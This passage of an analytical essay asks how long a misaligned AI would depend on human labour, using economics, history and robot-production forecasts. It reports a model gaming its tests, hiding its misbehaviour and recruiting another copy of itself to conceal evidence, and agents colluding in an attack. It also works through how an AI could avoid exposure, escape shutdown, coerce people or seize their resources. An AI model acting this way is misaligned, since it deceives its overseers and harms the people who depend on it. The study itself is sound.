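Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 could do. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

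An AI that hired GPT-5.6 Sol would be in much the same position as METR. It would get back work that passed its checks, then have to find out whether the job had been done. People can cheat on programming jobs too, but a person usually has to spend time looking for a way, while an agent can try hundreds of tricks in an afternoon. The speed that makes an agent cheap to hire therefore also makes weak checks more dangerous.

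There are reasons not to read too much into the result. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so better instructions might reduce the cheating. Cheating on a test is also very different from sabotage, since the model was still trying to produce something that would count as success. An employer with good tests could get a lot of honest work out of such a model, as Sumner did with the agents that rewrote Bun.

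OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model hid its misbehaviour, including attempts to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence. This reassured METR somewhat, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour and that the company was willing to report it. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) METR would be more worried if a later model seemed to behave much better, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

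These incidents could be encouraging to an AI choosing its workers. An instance that helps another deceive people might also work loyally for an AI that has something to hide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were breaking people's rules, but many of them carried out assignments from another agent. So AI systems that disobey people wouldn't necessarily disobey one another. Their disobedience does show that developers can't yet reliably give them the intended dispositions, and an AI that trained its own workers with the same methods might do no better.

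Employers may also stop checking their machines' work. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines companies giving AI systems more and more work because they are cheaper and more reliable than people. After months without an error, the companies drop their checks to save money. He argues that competition would then favour systems that deceive people and break rules when they can get away with it. An AI employer could make the same mistake with its own machines, though it might keep checking more easily because its attention would cost less than a human manager's.

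Copies of one system also tend to have the same faults. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of turning against the AI, one or two of them probably will. With 100 identical copies, there might be a 99% chance that none turn against it and a 1% chance that all of them do at once. An AI that a single informer would ruin should prefer the copies. An AI that could survive an informer, but not the loss of its whole workforce, might be better off with a mixture of people and machines.

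### The AI's own alignment problem

AI companies have trouble making systems that share their goals, and an AI that built other AI systems could have the same trouble. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would have good reason to avoid making itself more intelligent, because the improved system might not share its goals.

He starts with an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the computers that the first one runs on. Giving both systems the same goal doesn't solve the problem if each values only the paper clips it makes itself, because they will then compete for metal.

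The two systems could instead share a single score that rises whenever either of them makes a paper clip. Salib thinks this wouldn't work either, because an AI may not value what its training rewarded. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it was always worth collecting them. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It seemed to have learned to value the keys themselves.

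In the same way, the first AI might have come to value bending wire, while its successor's training might lead it to prefer casting paper clips in a mould. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider this a waste of wire. To prevent this mismatch, the first AI would have to find its real goals among the billions of numbers inside itself and copy them accurately into its successor. Nobody knew how to do this when Salib was writing.

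Much then depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making the improved version share its goals. Salib thinks this order is by far the most likely because it runs from the easiest to the hardest. Nearly everyone can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, a few people can build better AI, and nobody has solved the problem of passing on goals. So he predicted that progress would level off for a while once AI systems were about as capable as people, at least if the systems had any say. He accepts that an AI could improve itself safely once it knew how to pass on its goals, and that people might keep building more powerful systems regardless.

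Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* holds that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that it would help, but thinks the danger would usually outweigh the benefit. However, an AI that expected people to replace it next month could lose everything by waiting, so it might accept the danger and build a successor that shared most of its goals.

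A second objection is that an AI doesn't need to create anything new, because it can make exact copies of itself. Copying involves no further training, so the copies start with the same goals. Salib replies that the copies could still become rivals if each cared only about its own results. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He adds that large organisations often behave in ways that none of their members wanted.

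The objection seems stronger than the reply. Some of the agents in the July incident risked failing their own tasks to help others. That is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score, though OpenAI had trained them to work together. An AI could also delete each copy after it finished a job, leaving little time for the copy's goals to change. The main weakness of copies is that they can do only what the original can.

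Salib's argument is also weaker for most physical work, because a robot that changes disks doesn't have to be cleverer than the AI that owns it. The AI could make the difficult decisions itself and leave the robot to carry them out, so the robot would have little opportunity to make its own plans. The danger grows when the AI has to hand over judgement as well, for example to a system that runs a distant factory for months. People running the factory would also be hard to control, but they would be unlikely to become far more intelligent than their employer.

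### One rule for three jobs

An AI choosing between people and machines could add up all of these costs for each job:

cost per job = price + checking + (probability of betrayal × loss) + (development cost ÷ number of uses)

Development cost is what the AI must spend before an intermediary can do the job, such as the price of a robot. People usually require no development cost because somebody else has already raised and trained them. "Betrayal" means any serious departure from instructions, whether by a person or a machine. The table applies the rule to a piece of software, a failed disk, and a year of running a power station. The computing cost of the software comes from Sumner's rewrite of Bun, and the other figures are illustrative.

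| Job | Intermediary | Price | Checking | Betrayal × loss | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software module | Programmer | $5,800 | $500 | $1,000 | none |
| Software module | AI agent | $1,550 | $500 | $1,000 | none |
| Disk replacement | Person called out | $40 | almost none | almost none | none |
| Disk replacement | Robot | $5 | almost none | almost none | $30,000 |
| Power station, one year | 100 staff | $10 million | $1 million | $2 million | none |
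| Power station, one year | Machines | $4 million | $1 million | $2 million | $500 million |

The software module has 5,000 lines. An agent could write it for $1,550 at the 31 cents a line that Sumner's rewrite would have cost. His estimate of how long human engineers would have needed for that rewrite implies about 58 hours for this module, or $5,800 at $100 an hour. I assume the programmer and the agent have the same 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving a hidden fault that costs $1 million. The totals are $7,300 for the programmer and $3,050 for the agent.

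The agent would remain cheaper until its chance of leaving such a fault rose above about 0.5%, or five times the programmer's. A model that cheats as readily as GPT-5.6 Sol might well exceed that rate if the tests were poor. The AI could then spend up to $4,250 on more checking before the programmer became the better choice, so even a fairly untrustworthy agent is the better choice for most software.

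For the disk, the robot saves $35 a job, so it covers its $30,000 price after about 860 jobs. If all of Backblaze's failed disks were in one building, at twelve a day, that would take 71 days. If they were spread evenly over ten buildings, with a robot in each, each robot would take nearly two years to cover its price. But the $40 is the cost of calling somebody out. A technician who is already in the building might spend ten minutes on the disk, which costs about $5 in wages, and then the robot would never pay for itself. The calculation also assumes that a $30,000 robot could do the job reliably, which is optimistic in 2026.

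The result changes a lot if a person could do serious harm while changing the disk. Suppose the server held something the AI needed to hide, and each visit carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss. A visit would then cost $1,040 on average, and the robot would pay for itself after 29 jobs. An AI with a secret to protect could therefore want robots years before they were worth buying for an ordinary data centre.

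The power station is different because the machines would have to do hundreds of jobs, including rare ones such as dealing with a flood. At an assumed $500 million, developing them would cost far more than a year's wages. The staff cost $13 million a year in total, with a 1% yearly chance of a strike or sabotage that does $200 million of damage. The machines cost $7 million a year once they exist, so they save $6 million a year and would take 83 years to repay their development at one station. If the same designs worked at 100 stations, they would repay it in ten months. (This leaves out the cost of building each set of machines, which would lengthen both periods.)

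An AI might try to avoid the question by paying a contractor to run the power station. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) describes what can go wrong when a private company runs a public water system on a 30-year contract. As the contract nears its end, the company has less reason to maintain pipes it may soon have to hand over. A contractor at the power station could neglect the turbines in the same way, and the AI might not notice until they broke. Permanent staff would have more reason to maintain the turbines, particularly if they expected to work there for another twenty years.

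If all 100 staff knew about a secret plan, and each had a 1% chance a year of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 63% a year. Even if exposure cost the AI no more than sabotage, this risk would raise the expected loss from $2 million to about $127 million. Using the machines at a single station would then recover the cost of developing them in less than four years. If exposure led people to shut the AI down, it would lose everything it could still have achieved, and almost any spending on machines might look worthwhile.

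The staff of a power station don't need to know what the electricity is for, so a misaligned AI could employ them openly, pay them well and use the power as it liked. Its risk of being betrayed might be close to an ordinary employer's. It would have a strong reason to replace only the few people whose work showed them what it was doing.

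## Would people still be worth hiring if machines did everything better?

Even a robot that is cheaper and easier to control than a person can do only one job at a time. An AI with a limited number of robots might therefore hire people for work the robots would do better, because the robots have something more valuable to do. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used the same reasoning to explain why a country might import goods that it could make with less labour at home. His law depends on comparative advantage. The producer with a comparative advantage in a good is the one that gives up the least other output to make it, even if that producer is worse at making everything.

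### Hotdogs and buns

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the law with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania.

| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Buns given up per hotdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 2.25 |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1.5 |

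Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in total. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hotdogs and 20 on buns, or 50 in total.

The last column of the table shows why they should trade. In the six hours Freedonia takes to make ten hotdogs, it could have made 22.5 buns, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns per hotdog, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs, and Freedonia has it in buns. Both gain if they trade at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog.

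Suppose one hotdog trades for two buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hotdogs in 9 hours, then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. It gets everything it wanted for 25 hours of work instead of 26. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours and trades 15 of them, saving five hours. A different price would divide the gain differently. At 1.6 buns per hotdog, Freedonia would save 2.6 hours and Sylvania one.

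Suppose Freedonia is an AI, Sylvania is a group of people, and the AI is 1,000 times faster at making both products. It still gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, so it still gains by leaving some hotdogs to people. But the whole order would take it about 94 seconds alone and 90 seconds with trade. If arranging the exchange and checking the hotdogs took more than 3.6 seconds of its effort, it would do better to make everything itself.

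### The case for optimism

The economist Noah Smith applies this reasoning to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). He supposes that one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour doing a doctor's work, or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power as a doctor would mean giving up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to employ the human doctor even though the AI is five times as productive at the job.

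This works because computing power is limited and people don't need any to do their jobs. Smith argues that cheaper AI wouldn't change the conclusion, because more AI would make the world richer, and people would spend the extra wealth, making the most valuable uses of AI more valuable still. The AI would therefore always have something better to do than its least productive job.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that computing may not keep getting cheaper at the present rate. Today's chips have features about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible transistor gate would be about 0.34 nanometres wide, which leaves room for roughly a 140-fold improvement. But that figure compares lengths, and a chip is a surface, so shrinking everything 140-fold in both directions would fit almost 20,000 times as many parts on it. Engineers may never get near that, but the atomic limit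 alone doesn't show that computing will stay scarce.

### What the work would pay

Ricardo's law guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but it puts no lower limit on wages. A Sylvanian takes an hour to make a hotdog, and a Freedonian takes 36 minutes. If the Freedonians are machines, and an hour of machine time costs $100, a buyer might pay up to $60 for an hour of Sylvanian work. If the AI builds so many machines that an hour of machine time costs 10 cents, nobody will pay a Sylvanian more than 6 cents an hour. The Sylvanians still have a comparative advantage in hotdogs, but they can't live on that wage. They could stop trading and feed themselves if they had land.

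Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result by modelling an economy in which computing can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, a worker's wage approaches what the computing needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. This need not be bad for workers. In his model, output grows in proportion to computing power and labour, with no shortage of land to limit it, and average wages end up higher than before.

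Matthew Barnett is less hopeful about wages because he thinks something will run short. He sets out the argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), using a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *L* is labour, *K* is machinery and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *a* × *Y*/*L*. If AI systems can replace people in every job, building more of them has the same effect as adding workers.

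Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and that AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If the AI systems also multiply the machinery by 1,000, wages fall by only half, because land is then the only input that hasn't grown. Doubling the level of technology would then restore wages to their original level.

Much depends on whether invention keeps up. Barnett thinks it could for many years, even after AI systems do most kinds of work, but he expects it to slow eventually, while land and energy stay limited. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. In the past, wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because workers starved and the survivors' labor became more valuable. An AI workforce would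 remove this protection, since the machines could keep working for less than it costs to feed a person.

### Who controls the resources

Whether a person can live on their work also depends on who controls the things they need. Suppose a person uses $10 of land, food and energy a day to produce $20 of goods. Ignoring for now the cost of building it, a machine could use the same resources to produce $50 of goods a day.

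If the person owns the resources, they can live on them, work, and sell the goods to the AI for $15. The AI gains $5 a day, and the trade can continue as long as both want it. Someone who owned twice as much could live on half and rent the rest to the AI for up to $50 a day, more than they would earn by working.

If the AI controls the resources, it can use them to support the person and get $20 of goods a day, or to run the machine and get $50. Employing the person costs it $30 a day in lost output, even if the person asks only for food and shelter. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly says that people in this position would have a comparative advantage "only in theory."

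People can also lose out in a less obvious way, through the price of resources, if both they and the machines have to buy them.

| Price of the resources | Left from the person's $20 | Left from the machine's $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $40 |
| $20 | nothing | $30 |
| $40 | −$20 | $10 |

At $10, both can afford to buy. But the AI makes $40 on each purchase, so it has reason to build more machines and buy more resources, which pushes up the price. Once the price passes $20, a person whose only income is wages can't afford to live. This could happen without anyone stealing or breaking a contract.

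The cost of the machines limits how quickly the AI can replace people. Suppose the AI controls enough resources for 1,000 workers of either kind but has only 100 machines. It does best to run all the machines and support 900 people, who together produce $18,000 a day. Each new machine takes one person's place and adds $30 a day. If it costs $30,000, like the robot in the earlier examples, it takes 1,000 days to pay for itself. People would keep their jobs as long as the AI couldn't build machines quickly or cheaply enough to replace them.

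The disagreement between optimists and pessimists is therefore largely about which resource runs short first. If AI systems are short of chips or robots but have plenty of land and energy, they have good reason to leave work to people. If they can make as many machines as they like but are short of energy, they compete with people for it. Smith accepts this and now presents his essay as an argument for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use. He also thinks chips may be the tighter limit for a long time, because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little.

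Yudkowsky objects that people who rely on Ricardo's law assume every worker will continue to exist. The law compares trading with not trading, but a much stronger party may also be able to take what the other side owns. He gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could often gain more from Native American land than from the labour of the people living on it. Europeans also traded a great deal with Native Americans, particularly in furs and deerskins, but still took most of their land, so even a long and profitable trade may not protect the weaker side.

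### What happened to working horses

Horses are the best historical example of workers that stopped being worth their upkeep. The economist Wassily Leontief compared people to horses in 1983, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). For most of the nineteenth century, new technology did not seem to reduce demand for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches.

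Canals in England had much the same effect. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart. Cheaper transport led people to move more goods, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that overall demand for horses grew or at least held steady, though some people had expected the country to need far fewer. Canals and railways still left plenty of work that only a horse could do, until engines eventually took over almost all of it.

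The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Over the same period, the number of tractors rose to more than 4.5 million (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*).

Tractors replaced horses partly because a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for feed. In 1915, horses and mules consumed the produce of about 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers could use the difference to grow food for people. Farmers controlled the land, as the AI controls the resources in the second case above, and horses could not influence how farmers used it.

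Horses also needed a lot of care. Olmstead and Rhode cite government estimates that tractors saved American farmers about 940 million hours of field work in 1944, compared with the years around 1920, and another 760 million hours of caring for animals. So nearly half of the saving came from no longer having to look after the animals that did the work.

The change still took decades. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. Csorba (1959) found in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that by the late 1950s the remaining animals were most common in parts of the South where labour was cheap and many farmers grew small plots of cotton or tobacco. A tractor on such a farm would have stood idle too often to repay its cost, as would a robot in a building where few disks fail.

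Much of the decline in horses seems to have happened without slaughter, although Yudkowsky writes that cars sent them to glue factories. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, according to Csorba. The share averaged about 40% between 1948 and 1958, and most of the meat became food for cats and dogs. The total number of animals peaked five years before the number old enough to work, which suggests that farmers stopped breeding replacements while they were still using the horses they had. Ricardo's law takes the number of workers as given, but owners could choose how many horses there would be.

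Britain went through a similar change. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He writes that all of them could always have kept working at some wage, but that this wage "was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

People are in a better position than horses were. Nobody owns them, so an employer can't decide how many are born. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people own capital, can vote, and can revolt if voting fails. A person who owns shares in a robot company gains when robots replace workers. Voters can also share the proceeds more widely, as they did in Alaska, where a fund built from oil revenue paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

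These advantages are real but uneven. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, usually little more than 5% of the wealth. They also expect people to keep paying for human company, for example from teachers and therapists. That would keep some people employed by other people, but a technician's company would not matter to an AI that needs a cable replaced.

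### Whether AI systems would respect property

Barnett expects wages to fall but doesn't conclude that people will be poor. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people could live on investments, rent and government payments in a far richer economy. It compares humanity's future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. It admits that people who own almost nothing might starve, but considers the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, a group that excludes most of the world's population. Barnett and his co-authors run a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in a hopeful answer.

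All of this assumes that AI systems let people keep their property. Barnett has argued separately that they might, even if their goals were very different from ours. He imagines AI systems that can own property and sell their work. One that wanted paper clips could earn money and buy them, and a more skilled one would earn more. It could also make agreements with people, whereas Grace thought people don't trade with ants because they can't make agreements with them. Trying to seize power would be riskier than trading, because the plan might fail or leak, and fighting destroys things that both sides could have used.

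Barnett also argues that AI systems have a reason to protect people who can no longer earn a living. Each AI will become obsolete when better ones arrive, so if it helps to establish that the strong may take from the weak, those better AIs could take from it. People already respect the savings of pensioners who couldn't defend them by force, and he thinks AI systems could inherit that custom along with the rest of the law.

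This is a good argument when applied to AI systems that have roughly equal power and need courts to settle their disputes, but it gives them a weaker reason to include people. An ageing AI could be just as safe under a rule that protected only AI systems. European settlers had strict property laws among themselves, and those laws did little for the people whose land the settlers took. Barnett himself says people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case low wages would matter a great deal.

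The example of the $20 worker shows how strongly the law would have to deter theft. The AI gains $5 a day by buying the person's goods for $15. If it took the person's resources and ran the machine, it would gain $50 a day but lose the $5 from trade, leaving it $45 better off. A purely selfish AI would keep trading only if it expected theft to cost it more than $45 a day. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $450 for each day of theft, which a court couldn't collect from an AI that controlled the police.

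## How long would an AI need people at all?

Cotra counts an AI as self-sufficient if it could survive and keep copying itself even if every human died. An AI could replace every technician in its data centres and still be far from this, because it would also need machines to run the mines, the chip factories and the grid.

### What self-sufficiency would take

The machines would first have to keep the existing equipment working. Some of it would last for years without repair. At Backblaze's failure rate of 1.36% a year, about 87% of its disks would still work after ten years, provided the rate didn't rise as they aged. The electricity would probably stop much sooner, because many power stations need regular supplies of fuel and storms bring down lines. So the AI would need robots to maintain the grid long before it ran short of disks.

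Making more copies would be harder. At first, the AI systems could improve their software to fit more copies on the same chips, but these gains would eventually run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Cotra adds that they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

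An AI could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient, because the definition also depends on what people have let it run. If people still maintained the power stations and suddenly died, the AI might not have time to build robots that could take over. Cotra doesn't expect AI's use to lag behind its skills for long, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years.

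People would still be useful to an AI population that could survive without them. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) distinguishes three points in the automation of any industry. At "adequacy", machines can just barely produce something without people, though output would fall catastrophically if the people left. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the work would go better without people. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand still if nobody worked on farms. An AI population could survive alone once the industries that produce and run AI reached adequacy, but it would have reason to keep people at work until those industries reached supremacy.

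In *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, Trammell proposes measuring how close an industry is to running without people by the share of its product's price that goes to owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. If machines did everything, that share would be 100%. Suppose a computer sells for $1,000. The maker pays $300 in wages, keeps $200 as profit and spends $500 on parts. The parts company pays $300 in wages, keeps $200 as profit and buys nothing. In total, workers get $600 and owners of capital get $400, so capital's share is 40%.

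Real supply chains have many more steps, and industries buy from each other in circles. Trammell uses a table, *D*, of what each of 71 American industries spends on the products of the others. If *v* stands for a dollar spent on computers, the revenue it creates along the chain is:

*v* + *Dv* + *D*²*v* + *D*³*v* + … = (*I* − *D*)⁻¹*v*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *v* unchanged. He multiplies each industry's revenue by its profit margin, adds up the results to get capital's share, and then adjusts for taxes. For computers and electronics, capital's share stayed at about 40% for decades, through at least 2023, roughly the same as in the economy as a whole.

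Trammell asks others to check his data, and the measure has limits even if the data are right. Crude oil usually scores highest because much of its price goes to the oil field's owner, even though oil is no closer than other products to being produced without people. A chip designer with very high profits would also raise the score without replacing any workers. And a chain could reach 99% while still depending on a few hundred engineers. But the flat line suggests that decades of factory automation haven't brought computers noticeably closer to being made without people.

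### People first, then robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to transform physical work in three stages. In the first, people do the physical work, following detailed instructions from an AI system. In the second, robots replace them in factories that can build more robots and more factories. In the third, very small machines take over much of the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. The research organisation Forethought published this as a rough note and is less confident in it than in its usual work.

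AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs no new machines. A worker could wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and the AI could watch the job and give advice. It could also redesign the work of a whole factory or coordinate thousands of people on a large project. Forethought multiplies three gains to estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. *The industrial explosion*, a shorter account of the same argument, suggests this could happen within a few years.

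| Source of the gain | Forethought's estimate | More cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Better-run companies | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| More people doing manual work | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| All three together | 12 times, rounded to 10 | about 4 times |

The first estimate comes from studies in which the best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The second compares top companies with average ones. The third assumes that many office workers would move to manual jobs once AI could do their old ones. The cautious column uses the low end of the evidence for the first two estimates and an assumed figure for the third.

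This estimate may be too high. A company may be more productive partly because it has better workers, in which case multiplying the first two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Top companies may also have better machines, which an AI can't supply by giving advice. Doubling the number of builders does little good without more cranes or bricks. Workers would also have to put up with a camera and a voice in the ear all day. But even a fourfold increase would be enormous, and an AI could begin as soon as people agreed to take its instructions.

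### How quickly robots could build more robots

Organising people better gives a one-time gain, whereas robots that build robots can keep multiplying. The important number is therefore the robot doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots and factories would take to double itself. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought thinks a doubling might take about a year, even with today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

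Forethought reaches this figure in two ways. The first divides the value of factories and their machines by the value they add in a year. In 2022, American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. (Forethought gives these figures in billions by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Slow construction and factory workers' wages would lengthen that time, but Forethought expects running the factories around the clock to outweigh both. It then assumes that very capable AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

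Without that last assumption, the estimate would stay near two years. If new machines started work at once, compounding would cut the doubling time to about 17 months, but if a tenth of all machinery also wore out each year, it would rise again to about 22. The bigger simplification is to treat factories that make food or paper as if they could make robots. Manufacturers also buy ore and electricity from industries with their own machinery, which would have to grow too. Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?* describes a calculation that includes purchases between industries and still gives a doubling time of roughly a year if labour were free.

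Forethought's second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and Forethought doubles this because a robot directed by AI would work as well as the best workers. The robot would then do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at great expense. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about a year.

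This method depends heavily on the robot being as good as a very productive person. A robot with 30% of an average worker's hourly output would earn $36,000 a year even if it never stopped, so it would take nearly three years to earn back a $100,000 price, not counting repairs. Forethought also gives two different doubling times, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

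The speed of building robots may limit their numbers more than money does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats growth funded from the robots' own earnings as the slow case, because outside investors would rush to fund anything so profitable. It concludes that, with this investment, building speed would be the only limit on the number of robots, at least at first.

Building is slow, however. geohot (2026), whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, complains in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* of suppliers who send the wrong part, chips that warp during soldering, and cheap shipping from China that takes three weeks no matter how intelligent the customer is. Making a chip takes three months. These delays don't rule out a one-year doubling time, since chips can be made while the factory is being built. But according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in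 *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually over two years in the West. A one-year doubling time would require builders nearly everywhere to work at close to the best Chinese speed, unless robot makers could take over existing factories.

Forethought expects the number of robots to grow faster as they become cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, it thinks the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The table shows how long it would take to get from 100,000 useful robots to 100 million.

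| First doubling time | If it never changes | If growth speeds up twofold after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| 6 years | 60 years | 32 years |

Small machines might eventually reproduce much faster. Forethought uses animals to guess at the limit, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Some bacteria take less than ten minutes. But these organisms only have to copy themselves, while the machines in the third stage would need to be complex enough to build everything else the AI used, perhaps through several generations of other machines.

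### Why even a hostile AI would start with people

An AI that meant to replace people would still want many of them at first. Billions of people can already walk, use tools and follow spoken instructions, and many own phones. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for humanoids rose sharply, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if things went well.

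They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build other robots, so a very capable AI might do better. But the first wave of factories would be built before there were enough robots to help much. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building them would take around 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Most of the factory jobs wouldn't need advanced skills, so workers could train during construction. An AI that was good at giving instructions could probably shorten the training.

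A shortage of parts would also slow the AI down. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. To get more, the AI would have to persuade or pay suppliers to expand, and their factories employ people too. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

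People could speed up their own replacement by providing training data. In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes Tactus, a thin knitted glove from Meta that records the position of the hand and the force at each fingertip (Clark, 2026). He imagines an AI paying people to wear such gloves so that it could direct their work and collect data at the same time. The glove partly addresses Brooks's complaint that nobody has a good way to record touch, although a hand feels much more than the force at its fingertips.

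The first stage could therefore end sooner if the AI used more people. Cotra notes that misaligned AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. A few robots in a workshop would be easy to hide. The expansion Denain and Rivière describe would be hard to hide, but the AI wouldn't need to hide it if everyone thought the robots were for sale.

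### Why Cotra and Lee disagree by decades

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

They disagree less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but aren't very worried about it also expect AI to change the physical world slowly.

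When Cotra and Lee debated the question, Lee's main argument was that machines take years to spread after they first work. In about 2020 he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked, and he expected to see them everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger but the robots still weren't everywhere, probably because they needed engineering and maintenance and the profits were thin. He expects the move from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots to take 10 to 20 years.

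That is about what a constant doubling time of one to two years would give, starting from 100,000 robots. So Lee's view of how fast production could grow is close to Forethought's. He differs mainly because he thinks the good prototype doesn't exist yet and nobody knows when it will. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once manufacturing has started to grow, but said reliability is much harder to forecast. Waymo's cars could handle 99% of situations a decade ago, and it was hard to predict how long the rest would take.

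#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

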